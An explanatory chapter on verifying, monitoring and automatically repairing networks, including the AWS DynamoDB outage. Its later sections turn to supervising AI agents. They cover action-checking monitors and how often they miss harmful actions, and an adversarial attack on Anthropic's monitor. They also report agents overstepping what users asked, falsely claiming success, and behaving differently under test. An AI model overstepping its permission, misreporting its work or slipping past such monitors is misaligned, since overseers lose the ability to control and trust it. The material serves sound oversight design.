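Copying a whole network is expensive, but a partial copy can leave out routers that matter. Gao, Abhashkumar and colleagues at ByteDance reviewed the company's past incidents and concluded that it is hard to tell which devices a replica can safely omit. Their emulator, Crescent, uses the repetitive layout of data centres to reduce the number of devices it needs.

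An emulator shows only what happened in one run, so any packet that nobody sent remains untested. *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification* (Krentsel, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype at Google that combines emulation with exhaustive search. It lets emulated routers settle, then copies their forwarding tables into Batfish's search engine, which tests every possible packet. A replica of 30 routers from Google's network, with full production settings and millions of recorded routes, took 12 to 17 minutes to start and about three more to settle. The team also started 1,000 emulated devices on a cluster of 17 machines.

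This combination still covers only one environment per run. It can test every single-link failure with a separate run for each, but the number of runs grows very quickly when two or three links fail at once. The final tables can also depend on which message arrives first, so two runs with identical settings may end differently. Minesweeper's formula is better suited to questions about multiple failures or message order, provided its description of the routers is right.

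### How well this works in practice

One of the best-known deployments is Alibaba's Hoyan, which by 2020 had been checking important configuration changes to the company's worldwide network for more than two years. Routers from different manufacturers can react differently to equivalent settings, so Hoyan compares its predictions with the live network and flags mismatches so engineers can correct the model. This comparison only catches quirks that have already appeared in production. At ByteDance, many of the quirks that caused incidents were undocumented and had not appeared in production before.

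Microsoft described a different approach in 2019 for its Azure data centres. Their layout is regular enough for engineers to derive what each router's table should contain. Software can then check each router separately against its expected table, without assembling a consistent picture of the whole network.

Some companies run Batfish automatically on every network change, and some engineers try it on a single risky one. One engineer expected to edit two devices to change how a network connected to its internet provider. Batfish showed that routing rules elsewhere would interfere with the plan, and after several attempts the engineer found a correct change, which involved ten devices. The engineer told Brown and colleagues that Batfish had saved days of debugging.

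Krentsel and colleagues report much less encouraging findings. Of the 30 network engineers they surveyed, about two thirds had heard of network verification but only 30% had tried it. None of the ten engineers they interviewed was using Batfish at work, though two had tried to. Google tried and failed to use Batfish between 2017 and 2021. In 2025, the researchers gave it 1,500 of Google's production configurations, and it couldn't read any of them because they used features it doesn't support.

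The survey is small and recruited people through online forums, so its percentages are rough. The 1,500 failures are stronger evidence, but they come from one very large company with unusually complicated equipment. Brown and colleagues built Batfish, so their examples come from places where it works. They also mention that some engineers choose settings that Batfish supports, which Google can hardly do for its whole network. Batfish seems valuable for networks that fit its model but nearly useless for others.

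### What a passed check leaves open

A model can be wrong without anyone noticing. Krentsel and colleagues connected three routers in a row and gave the same settings to Batfish and to the manufacturer's real software. Batfish reported that the middle router couldn't reach the first one, while the real routers all reached each other. The cause was the order of two lines in the settings. Batfish wrongly required another command to prepare a port before the port could have an address, so it ignored an address that came first. This was a false alarm, but a similar mistake about a filter could make a dangerous change look safe.

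According to Brown and colleagues, most such errors come from behaviour that manufacturers never documented, and they rarely come from differences between software versions. One example is what a router does with announcements when its configuration names a filter that doesn't exist. The misspelled name at the university created this same situation.

A single model also can't reveal faults that arise when different manufacturers' routers interact. In Google's network, one manufacturer's routers sent an unusual but valid announcement that crashed the routing software on another manufacturer's routers, causing a partial outage. Emulation with both manufacturers' software could have caught the fault if the test had happened to produce that announcement.

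Even with a perfect model, a checker can prove only the properties that someone has written down, and operators often have no such list. Beckett and colleagues had none for the 152 networks they checked, so they tested four properties that any network of that type should have. Good properties are also hard to write. "Group A should reach group B" could mean that every computer in A reaches every computer in B, that each computer in A reaches at least one in B, or that at least one in A reaches at least one in B. If the operator picks the strictest reading, the checker may report a violation when a router drops packets with forged sender addresses, even though the router should drop them. Many such reports can make a real error hard to find.

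Most of these properties concern where packets can go. The stadium operator's reservation of 60% of the radio capacity for ten emergency calls would satisfy them all, since every spectator's packets still have a permitted path. Some research methods can prove limits on speed and delay, but so far only for restricted kinds of traffic.

The checker also has bugs of its own. A bug in an audit tool at Meta let through the command that took the company offline in 2021. Batfish has two separately written engines for following packets, one for sets of packets and one for single packets. Its developers routinely sample each engine's answers and test them on the other, which has exposed errors in features such as address translation. But both engines start from the same reading of the configuration files. If Batfish drops a line while reading, as it did with the three routers, both engines will give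 the same wrong answer.

### Checking an AI agent's actions

Checking changes before they are applied carries over most directly to agents that configure networks. Batfish and Minesweeper check a configuration in the same way whether a person or a language model wrote it. Zhang and colleagues favour letting the language model propose a change while verification and authorisation outside it determine whether the change goes ahead. Even if an agent badly misunderstood its instructions, it could not open a path that a written property forbids, as long as the checker's model of the network is accurate.

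Agents that manage files, databases or cloud accounts have no equivalent of a forwarding table to check. Researchers have instead built rule-checkers that intercept an agent's action before it runs. Wang, Poskitt and Sun published one called AgentSpec in 2025. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule might be triggered when the agent is about to run a command, and apply if the command deletes files outside the project folder. The response can be to stop the agent, ask a person, substitute another action or have the model reconsider. In their tests, the rules prevented unsafe actions in over 90% of cases with agents that run code, and added only milliseconds of delay. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for simulated robots caught about 71% of the hazardous actions.

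Checking a tool call against a rule is as mechanical as intersecting two patterns, but the two checks differ in how much a pass proves. In the four-bit network, every packet has one of 16 headers, the routers' functions specify what happens to each, and the operator's rule is about those same bits. If the overlap is empty, the rule therefore holds for every packet, including those nobody thought of.

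A tool call is often free text, and its effect depends on the system that receives it. The company with the unused storage could block every use of the delete command on disks that contain a backup, but this wouldn't stop an agent from overwriting the disk, setting the backups to expire after zero days, or running a script it wrote earlier. The rule's author can add a line for each of these, but can't tell when the list is complete. A more powerful rule language wouldn't fix this, because no program can determine for every possible script whether it will delete something.

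The deletion tool that accepts only a list of disks gets much closer to the network's guarantee, provided the agent has no other way to change storage. Software can look up every disk in the inventory and reject the list if any of them holds the only copy of a backup. If the inventory is correct, this check covers every list the agent could submit. Blocking every action that no rule allows also helps, because actions nobody foresaw then fail. However, the agent will get stuck more often, and a single broad permission such as "may run commands" brings back the original problem.

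Rules that examine one action at a time can also miss harmful combinations. An agent might have permission to copy a customer list into a shared folder and to make that folder public. Header space analysis handles the corresponding problem in networks by applying each router's function to the output of the previous one. Doing the same for an agent requires a description of how each action changes the system, and most office software has no such description.

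Rehearsal needs no such description. The company can let the agent work on a copy of its storage and then see which disks are missing, whichever method the agent used. But the agent may choose different actions when it does the job for real, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Recording the rehearsed actions and replaying them exactly is therefore safer than letting the agent decide again. The recording can still go out of date. If a colleague moves the only copy of a backup onto one of the listed disks after the rehearsal, the replay will delete that backup unless something checks the inventory again just before each deletion.

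## Checking that the running network still meets the goal

A correctly configured network can still fail its users, for example when traffic exceeds a link's capacity or a server responds on the network but doesn't provide its service. Assurance is meant to catch such failures.

*Service Assurance for Intent-Based Networking Architecture* (Claise, Quilbeuf and colleagues, 2023) describes how software can check a service by breaking it down into the components it depends on, scoring the health of each one and combining the scores. The internet's main standards body issued the document as RFC 9417, but it is informational, so no manufacturer has to follow it.

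### Tracing a bad score to its cause

One example is a tunnel, a connection that carries traffic between two routers as if a private cable joined them. The software reads the tunnel's configuration and builds a graph of everything the tunnel depends on, down to the routers. Each component gets a score from 0 (broken) to 100 (working as expected), and any score below 100 must come with a symptom that explains it.

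Suppose a physical port on router 1 is corrupting some packets. RFC 9417 doesn't specify a formula for combining scores, so the invented scores below give each component the lowest score among its own measurements and the components it depends on.

| Component | Depends directly on | Its own measurements | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel service | Both tunnel interfaces, IP connectivity | Normal | 60 |
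| Tunnel interface 1 | Physical port 1 | Normal | 60 |
| Tunnel interface 2 | Physical port 2 | Normal | 100 |
| IP connectivity | Both physical ports, routing protocol | Normal | 60 |
| Routing protocol | Nothing further | Normal | 100 |
| Physical port 1 | Router 1 | High error rate | 60 |
| Physical port 2 | Router 2 | Normal | 100 |
| Router 1 | Nothing further | Normal | 100 |
| Router 2 | Nothing further | Normal | 100 |

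An engineer who starts at the tunnel and follows the scores of 60 down the graph reaches port 1 by either route, and stops there because router 1 scores 100. The engineer can also follow the graph up from port 1 to list every service that uses it, which helps the operator decide what to repair first.

The lowest-score rule is too harsh for a service with a spare path. If one of two paths fails, the service should get a reduced score and a symptom such as "No redundancy". RFC 9417 also allows informational dependencies, whose symptoms pass up the graph without lowering any score.

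Routers stream measurements continuously where they can, and the software polls the rest. The routers' clocks have to agree, or nobody could tell whether the errors on port 1 and the trouble in the tunnel happened at the same time. If a reading is missing, the software can record −1 instead of a score, so that the gap isn't mistaken for a healthy reading.

Upgrading router 1 would set off alarms for every component that depends on it. To prevent this, the operator can flag the router as under maintenance, and those components then report only that the router is under maintenance. The flag has to identify the person or process that asked for it. It can hide a real fault that begins during the work.

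All of this relies on engineers describing the dependencies correctly. If one team decides that a port depends on its link and another decides that the link depends on the port, the software is left with a circular dependency. The simplest remedy in RFC 9417 is to leave the newly added service unmonitored until the teams resolve the conflict.

### Correct settings and an unmet goal

Configuration drift means that a device's settings no longer match the ones on record. For example, an engineer might open a filter to test something and forget to close it. Software can detect drift by fetching the running configuration and comparing it line by line with the recorded one.

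That comparison can't show whether the network still does what the operator wanted. The stadium's cells could keep every approved setting while a new stand adds 5,000 seats and the delay on emergency calls climbs past 20 milliseconds. Catching this requires the compliance assessment that Clemm and colleagues describe, which checks the network's behaviour against the operator's intent.

The network can also meet its goal when its settings don't match the record. Suppose the engineer at three in the morning had moved traffic away from a failing piece of equipment. Customers would have service because of the mismatch, and software that automatically restored the recorded settings would cut them off. The software should therefore check the service before it changes any settings.

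### Faults that health reports miss

Many components report their health with a heartbeat, a short message sent at regular intervals to show that they are still running. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes a failure of this method in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Some virtual machines lost their outside network connection, for example because of a driver bug. Their heartbeats still arrived because they went through software on the same physical server and didn't use the broken connection. The management system therefore kept recording the machines as healthy, and no repair began until a customer complained.

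Huang and colleagues call this a gray failure, which they define as a fault that at least one user of a system observes but the system's own monitoring misses. They found that gray failures caused most incidents in the cloud systems they worked on. Li and Huang (2024) were still presenting new Azure cases in *Gray Failure* seven years later.

Spare equipment gives little protection against gray failures. Suppose a data centre has *n* core switches, and a web request needs answers from *m* servers, each reached through a randomly chosen switch. The chance that the request uses a particular switch at least once is

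1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m

If a request contacts 20 servers and each connection goes through one of 4 switches at random, the chance that the request uses a given switch at least once is 1 − 0.75^20, or 99.7%. The network reroutes traffic through the other three if that switch fails completely, but keeps using it if it silently drops some packets, so nearly every request is exposed to the fault.

Operators don't necessarily track down these faults. In *Do you care about "gray" failures?*, the network engineer Ytti (2021) wrote that networks have them "all the time" and that he almost never cares unless a customer does. He thinks that if a network appears to have none, its operators probably can't detect them.

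One way to see them is to test the service from the user's side. In Microsoft's Pingmesh, for example, servers send test traffic to each other and measure the delay. At the stadium, the operator could leave a phone in the stand that places a test call every minute. But the phone can't keep ringing the emergency number, and calls to a test number may not get the same priority. Probes will also miss the fault if a router drops only one type of packet and they use another. Sending more probes helps, but it adds load to a network that may already be performing poorly.

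In *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software*, Lou, Huang and Smith (2020) measured how much various detectors miss. They first studied 100 cases in which part of a server program had failed while the rest kept running. In 48 cases some function was stuck, and in 15 the program failed silently, with results such as lost data or wrong answers. The median diagnosis took six days and five hours.

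They then reproduced 22 partial failures, seven of them from the first study, in six large programs. The programs' built-in heartbeats were no help at all, so the team added other detectors:

| Detector | Failures caught, of 22 | Highest false-alarm rate per check |
|---|---|---|
| Test requests to internal functions | 3 | 0% |
| Monitoring the responses clients receive | 7 | Not given |
| Monitoring memory, disks and threads | 9 | 6.3% |
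| Scanning logs and performance figures | 11 | 9.6% |
| All of the above together | 14 | Not given |
| OmegaGen, the team's own tool | 20 | 1.2%, or 0.07% with a validation step |

Monitoring from the client's side missed 15 of the 22 failures because they affected internal work, where problems aren't immediately visible to clients. OmegaGen runs reduced copies of a program's riskier operations, such as writing to a disk, inside the live program. Its result is impressive, but Lou and colleagues built the tool and chose the cases, so it may do less well elsewhere. It is also weak at detecting failures that produce wrong results without an error.

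### Why most alarms can be false

A check that runs every second runs 86,400 times a day, so a 1.2% false-alarm rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms daily. The validation step would cut that to about 60.

The problem is worse when real trouble is rare. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for software that monitors AI models, uses two standard measures. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Neither measures the share of alarms that are real, because that also depends on how common harm is.

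Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's AI agents take a million actions a day and 100 of them are harmful. The monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

- True alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Share of alarms that are real: 95 / 10,094 = 0.94%

Reviewing them all at two minutes per alarm would take about 42 people working full time. A monitor that caught every harmful action would add only five true alarms. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one harmless action in 10,000.

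People who review long runs of harmless requests also get worse at spotting dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid participants approved or refused commands from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Each participant got one clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The participants weren't working on their own projects, so engineers with something to lose might do better, but the decline is a bad sign for plans to have people review 10,000 alarms a day.

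Alarm correlation reduces the number of alarms by looking for what they have in common. Azure's virtual machines keep their disks in a separate storage cluster, so when a machine loses its disk, the fault may lie in the machine, the storage or the network between them. Huang and colleagues recall teams blaming each other because nobody had clear evidence. Pooling the failures and placing them on a map of the equipment can show where the fault is. If 300 machines lose their disks in the same minute and all connect through one switch, the operator can investigate that switch first. *Deepview* describes an Azure system that used this approach to cut unexplained disk failures from tens of thousands to several hundred, and the time to detect an incident to under ten minutes.

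A supervisor could group agents' alarms by session, tool or task. If 6,000 of the 9,999 false alarms came from one harmless nightly script, a reviewer could deal with them together. Silencing all of the script's alarms would be risky, because a harmful action inside it would go unnoticed. Grouping also does little to help a reviewer catch a single harmful deletion that has nothing in common with any other alarm.

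A second-stage check instead examines each alarm more carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor in which a language model quickly decides whether to block an action, then reviews each decision to block with step-by-step reasoning. The second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%, but it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% because it can clear harmful actions that the first stage flagged and can't catch those that the first stage missed.

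On the invented million actions, the first stage alone would raise about 93 true alarms and 85,000 false ones, so one alarm in about 900 would be real. Both stages together would raise 83 true alarms and 4,000 false ones, so one in 49 would be real. Adding the second stage would prevent 81,000 false alarms each day but let ten more harmful actions through.

Few of those alarms need to reach a person. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job, and Claude Code brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm usually leads to just one retry. Automatic responses can be more disruptive, as AWS found when its health checks removed working equipment.

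### Measured accuracy of agent monitors

Anthropic's 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Sampling error alone could plausibly put the true figure anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had permitted the action. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the monitor treated this as consent to overwrite the project's recorded history.

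*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a language model as an auditor on a benchmark of safe and unsafe agent runs. The auditor flagged a run if it judged one action malicious or three suspicious. In another version, rules decided when to call the auditor. After tuning, this version used less than a third as much text and halved the false alarms, but it missed more unsafe runs.

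*Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account of a stress test on besthub.dev, reports a much worse result. The test deliberately put things the agent was allowed to change next to similar things it wasn't.

| Monitor | What it judged | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first stage | Single actions in real use | 93.4% | 8.5% |
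| Anthropic, both stages | Single actions in real use | 83% | 0.4% |
| *Efficient Auditing*, full audit | Whole benchmark runs | 81.5% | 11.8% |
| *Efficient Auditing*, tuned rules first | Whole benchmark runs | 72.8% | 5.9% |
| Anthropic's monitor, stress test | Single ambiguous actions | 19% | 19.8% |

The tests differ too much to rank the monitors from these rows. Anthropic's monitor caught 83% of harmful actions in one test and 19% in another, and it blocked 89% of the obviously dangerous commands that the 1,053 people had mostly approved. A company that wants to know how a monitor would perform on its agents will have to test it on its own cases, including ambiguous ones.

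Monitors can improve. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's monitor with synthetic examples and suggested fixes. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks, including some that Anthropic had never had access to. No false-alarm rate was reported for that test, so it is unclear whether the monitor got better at telling attacks from harmless activity or just flagged more of everything.

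### Checking the result instead of the agent's account

The company whose agent deletes unused storage could read the agent's closing message, "212 disks deleted, all backups intact", but that is about as informative as a heartbeat. Checking the inventory is better because the agent doesn't write it. But if the agent had also deleted an encryption key that looked unused, the inventory would still list every backup disk, even though none of them could be read. The company would find this out by trying to restore a file from backup, which is like placing a test call from the stand.

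This independence matters because agents sometimes report success when they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used simulated customer-service tasks in which a database showed whether the agent had really made the change. Five language models tried to spot false claims of success by reading the agents' transcripts. Advani scored each model by how often it rated a random false claim as more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing scores 0.5. No model scored above 0.65 with any prompt, even with the full task specification, and the models tended to believe agents that sounded confident.

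Confident wording can also mislead a monitor that judges actions before they run. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and tool results before passing the record to its monitor, because it found that including them made the monitor worse at catching overreach. When it also removed the user's messages, the monitor missed even less overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The monitor has to compare the agent's actions with the user's instructions, just as network assurance compares the network's behavior with the intent.

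*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a simple monitor that made an agent withhold answers that looked unreliable. In one test, the useful part of the monitor counted errors from the agent's tools. Another part looked for numbers in the answer that no tool had supplied, and did worse than chance, partly because it flagged list numbering and dates. In a second test, the monitor withheld 186 answers. An unmonitored run got 100 of these wrong, fewer than the about 130 wrong answers expected if 186 had been picked at random.

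Checks on results carry over well to agents that change records, because a supervisor can read the database, the inventory or the bill directly. For a task such as summarising a long report, the supervisor has no such record to check, so someone has to read the report. Checks on results also can't replace a monitor that blocks actions, because they find damage only after it has happened.

Network monitoring tools also compare a component's behavior with its own past. OmegaGen caught one failure because an operation's average delay had risen tenfold. A supervisor could do the same with an agent's activity log, and engineers have proposed standards for recording such logs. If an agent normally deletes five disks a night and is about to delete 212, the supervisor should check why. In one of Advani's benchmarks, agents that falsely claimed success had typically read data without changing any,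 and a simple detector trained on past sequences of actions scored 0.95 on new tasks.

That detector learned from many runs of similar work. An agent with a different job every day has no comparable history, so an unusual night may only mean that somebody gave it an unusual task. A baseline that updates itself can also adapt to gradual change. If the agent deletes one more disk each night than the night before, deleting 212 in one night will eventually look normal.

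## Automatic fault recovery and repairs that interfere with each other

Once monitoring finds a fault, software can respond at three speeds. A router can switch to a stored backup route in milliseconds. A mobile network takes longer to widen the coverage of the cells around a failed one. Software that diagnoses and repairs equipment may finish a repair in seconds but wait days for a convenient time to start it. Most of these repairs work. The hardest failures arise when several repairs run at once and one creates a fault that triggers another.

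### Backup routes worked out in advance

When a link breaks, routers normally exchange messages and recalculate their routing tables, and they lose packets in the meantime. To shorten this interruption, a router can compute and store a backup route to each destination in advance. When a link fails, the router switches to the backup without contacting other routers, usually within tens of milliseconds.

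The backup has to be a neighbour that won't send the packets straight back. Suppose router S reaches destination D at a cost of 4, and its neighbour N is at a distance of 2 from S. N is a safe backup if

distance(N, D) < distance(N, S) + distance(S, D)

The right-hand side is 6, the distance from N to D through S. If N has a route to D that avoids S and has a distance of 5, S can store N as the backup. If that route has a distance of 7, N sends its traffic for D through S, so if S used N as the backup, the two routers would pass packets back and forth after a failure.

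The formula leaves out capacity. *A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability* (Meza, Xu and colleagues, 2018) describes an incident on 25 October 2013, when a faulty module in a Facebook switch made traffic drop. The traffic shifted rapidly to other devices, but web and cache servers ran out of processing power under the influx and failed 2.4% of requests until service recovered five minutes later.

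### Covering for a dead cell

A mobile network loses a cell when a base station's hardware or software fails. Some failed cells raise an alarm. Others are "sleeping", meaning they serve no users but report no fault, so software has to infer the failure from traffic figures. ETSI's *Self-healing concepts and requirements* (2017), the European edition of a 3GPP specification, sets out the steps that follow.

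The software collects more measurements and diagnoses the fault. It saves the current configuration if it may need to restore it later, then tries a repair, such as restarting the cell's software or switching to spare hardware. If the fault persists, it returns to the diagnosis and tries again. If it reaches a limit on attempts or time, it can restore the saved configuration. It reports the result to the operator whether or not the repair worked.

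While the cell is down, its neighbours can cover part of its area. *LTE Advanced* (Holma and Toskala, 2012) describes raising the neighbours' transmit power and tilting their antennas less steeply towards the ground. Each neighbour then has more users to serve with the same capacity. If a cell beside the stadium failed during the match, the stadium's own cells might take over the nearby streets when they had the least capacity to spare. Under ETSI's specification, operators should therefore be able to list which cells the software may reconfigure.

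When the failed cell comes back, the software has to shrink its neighbours' coverage again, normally by restoring their old settings. But those settings may be wrong if they caused the outage, or if somebody has added or moved cells since.

### Software that repairs equipment

At Facebook, now Meta, management software watches switches for skipped heartbeats and inconsistent settings. It can restart a port, restart the whole device, or wipe and restore the device's storage. If that fails, it opens a ticket for a technician. Meza and colleagues give its results for April 2018:

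| Device | Faults repaired automatically | Average wait before repair | Average repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack switch | 99.7% | 1 day | 2.91 seconds |
| Fabric switch, which links racks | 99.5% | 3 days | 4.45 seconds |
| Core device, which links data centres | 75% | 4 minutes | 30.1 seconds |

Core devices did worse because many ran suppliers' software that the repair system couldn't work with.

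The two 99% figures are less impressive than they look because most of the repairs were simple. Half consisted of turning a port off and on again, and another 32.4% restarted a service because a backup of configuration files had failed. In a further 8.5%, which the study also counts as repairs, the software gathered details about a broken fan or an unresponsive device and called a technician. The faults that the software did not fix were harder. Engineers blamed maintenance work for 17% of the data-centre network incidents that disrupted Facebook's services between 2011 and 2018, and recorded no clear cause for 29%.

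Newer systems use language models for diagnosis. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), by an engineer who works on Microsoft Azure's networks, describes one that runs in a large cloud network. One agent classifies the incident, a second plans a repair, a third carries it out, and a fourth checks the result and reverses the repair if it failed. The system resolves over 90% of incidents of well-understood types, in minutes where engineers took hours. Fewer than 5% of its repairs were unnecessary.

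Malik gives no incident counts, so these rates are hard to compare with Meta's. The 90% also applies only to faults that engineers already knew how to fix. The system learns its procedures by recording how engineers resolve incidents, and it passes unfamiliar ones to a person.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a far more serious failure of self-repairing software on 19 and 20 October 2025, in its Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to DNS, the system that turns names into the numeric addresses of machines. (All times here are Pacific.)

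DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Its hundreds of thousands of DNS records direct requests to load balancers, which spread the requests across servers. AWS updates the records automatically to add capacity and route around broken hardware.

Two programs, the Planner and the Enactor, share this work. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly issues a new plan, which lists the load balancers for each of DynamoDB's endpoints (the names that customers connect to) and how much traffic each load balancer should get. The Enactor installs the plan. AWS runs three independent Enactors in separate groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one fails. Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. When it finishes, it deletes plans much older than the one it just applied.

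Shortly before midnight, one Enactor ran into unusual delays. AWS hasn't published the plan numbers, so those in this table are invented:

| Step | Enactor A | Enactor B | Plan in force at the main endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes plan 101 and confirms that it is newer than plan 100 | Idle | 100 |
| 2 | Keeps retrying its updates at other endpoints while the Planner issues plans 102 to 120 | Idle | 100 |
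| 3 | Still retrying | Takes plan 120 and quickly installs it everywhere | 120 |
| 4 | Reaches the main endpoint and installs plan 101 | Begins deleting old plans | 101 |
| 5 | Continues | Deletes plan 101 because it is 19 versions out of date | None |

Deleting plan 101 removed every address for the main endpoint. From 11:48 PM, customers and AWS's own services could not open new connections to DynamoDB through that endpoint.

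Enactor A's check was correct when it ran but out of date by step 4. AWS guarded against two Enactors writing at once by making each update a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. This prevented any endpoint from ending up with a mixture of two plans, but it didn't stop an obsolete plan from replacing a newer one.

Either of two changes would have stopped the sequence. If the transaction in step 4 had also compared plan numbers, it would have rejected plan 101. If the clean-up in step 5 had skipped any plan still in use, customers would have received an outdated list of load balancers, most of which would probably still have worked.

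The automation couldn't repair the damage either. Running three Enactors protected AWS against the loss of one, but with the active plan gone, the system was in an inconsistent state that prevented all three from installing later plans. Engineers had to restore the records by hand.

### How the recovery went wrong

Engineers identified the DNS problem by 12:38 AM and restored the records by 2:25 AM. The original fault lasted less than three hours, but AWS needed until 2:20 PM to get most of its other services back to normal.

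EC2, which rents out virtual machines, keeps a lease on each physical server, a temporary record that a management program has to renew every few minutes. Renewal depends on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was down, virtual machines that were already running carried on, but the leases gradually expired, and EC2 can't start a new virtual machine on a server without one. When DynamoDB recovered, the management program tried to set up new leases across the whole fleet, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and further attempts joined the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 AM engineers limited incoming work and began restarting the program's machines, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 AM every server had a lease.

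New virtual machines could then start, but a second program that sent them their network settings soon fell behind. The load balancers' health checks began testing machines before their settings arrived. The checks failed even where the equipment was healthy, so software removed it from service, then returned it when a later check passed. Repeatedly removing and returning equipment put extra load on the health-check system and delayed its checks, which triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. Engineers switched the failover off at 9:36 AM, and the connection errors ended.

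Other automatic repairs stalled. Redshift, a data-analysis service, responds to expired credentials by replacing the machines involved. It couldn't get replacements while EC2 was impaired, so some customers' systems stayed unavailable partway through the replacement. AWS restored the last of them at 4:05 AM on 21 October.

AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race and add protection against incorrect plans. It also planned to cap how much capacity health checks can remove, test the lease recovery, and limit incoming work based on queue length.

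### Two control loops at one cell boundary

The interfering programs at AWS belonged to one company and mostly served one goal. Control loops in radio networks often have different goals, and they can undo each other's work indefinitely even when none of them has a bug.

Suppose a phone at the boundary between cells A and B switches to B when B's signal, plus an offset set by the operator's software, is more than 1 decibel stronger than A's. It switches back when A's signal is more than 1 decibel stronger than B's plus the offset. Raising the offset therefore makes phones more likely to use B. A load balancer adjusts the offset to relieve crowded cells, and a handover optimiser adjusts it to prevent dropped connections. In this invented case, 30 phones receive A's signal 4 decibels more strongly than B's.

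| Step | What happens | Offset for B | Cell serving the 30 phones | Load on A | Load on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal operation | 0 dB | A | 90% | 40% |
| 2 | Load balancer reacts to crowding in A | 6 dB | B | 70% | 60% |
| 3 | Handover optimiser reacts to dropped connections in B | 0 dB | A | 90% | 40% |
| 4 | Load balancer reacts to crowding in A | 6 dB | B | 70% | 60% |

At step 2, B's signal counts as 2 decibels stronger than A's (−4 + 6), so the phones move to B. At step 3 the offset is gone and A's signal is 4 decibels stronger, so they return to A. If the two loops take turns and one acts every five minutes, the 30 phones make 360 handovers an hour and neither problem gets solved.

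*Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 106 papers, calls this a direct conflict because both loops change the same setting. In an indirect conflict, the loops change different settings that affect the same thing. For example, one might adjust the offset while the other tilts an antenna, and both changes would shift the boundary. An implicit conflict comes from a side effect that nobody has recorded, so software can detect it only after performance drops.

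One implicit conflict began when an air conditioner broke and a server overheated. A program that manages temperature put the server to sleep, but the load balancer treated it as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites this incident to show how hard such conflicts are to foresee, since designers rarely include temperature when they model load.

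### Priorities, locks, timing and coordinators

3GPP's *TS 28.627* (2018) lists policies that operators can set for conflicts like the one between A and B. Operators can rank the functions, weight their targets, forbid further changes to a setting for some time, or restrict the setting to a range of values.

Each would help the 30 phones differently. If the handover optimiser has priority, the offset stays at 0 and the phones stop moving, but A remains crowded. If every change locks the offset for an hour, the phones move only once an hour, but connections in B keep dropping until the lock expires. If the offset is capped at 2 decibels, only phones whose signal from A is less than 1 decibel stronger than their signal from B would move. The 30 phones would stay where they are, and the load balancer could still relieve A a little.

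*Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps in Open Radio Access Networks* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) describes a 200-second simulation in which a load balancer and a handover optimiser shared a network. When the two conflicted, the coordinating software rejected the lower-ranked program's change and blocked that program from making further changes for a cooldown period.

| Result | No coordination | Load balancer first | Handover optimiser first |
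|---|---|---|---|
| Average user satisfaction with speed | 63.3% | 63.0% | 65.5% |
| Blocked calls | 547 | 508 | 542 |
| Lost radio links | 204 | 217 | 204 |
| All handovers | 5,630 | 5,701 | 5,415 |
| Back-and-forth handovers | 3,371 | 3,476 | 3,273 |

According to the paper's abstract, back-and-forth handovers and lost links fell significantly. In the table, the better ranking cuts back-and-forth handovers by 3% and leaves lost links unchanged. About 60% of handovers were back-and-forth in all three runs, so priority and a lock did little to reduce the main symptom. Giving the load balancer priority made most results worse.

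Another option is to run the control loops on separate timescales. If the load balancer acts once a day and the handover optimiser every five minutes, the slow loop can react to the settled results of the fast one. But different speeds can cause conflicts too. *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an operator enlarges one customer's share of a network. The radio loop takes capacity from a neighbouring share within a fraction of a second. The loop that adjusts the wired network needs up to several minutes, and a third program is already admitting users to the larger share. Until the slowest loop catches up, the neighbouring share misses its delay target, even though every program has acted correctly.

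A coordinator can look at the loops together. According to Janz and colleagues, ETSI's group on zero-touch management (ZSM) has the most developed scheme among the standards bodies. The scheme gives each loop a priority, lets a coordinator switch individual actions on or off, and puts actions on the same equipment in order. Software can check for conflicts before an action and assess its effects afterwards. For the 30 phones, a coordinator with both sets of measurements might set an offset of 3 decibels, which moves only the phones whose signal from B is nearly as good.

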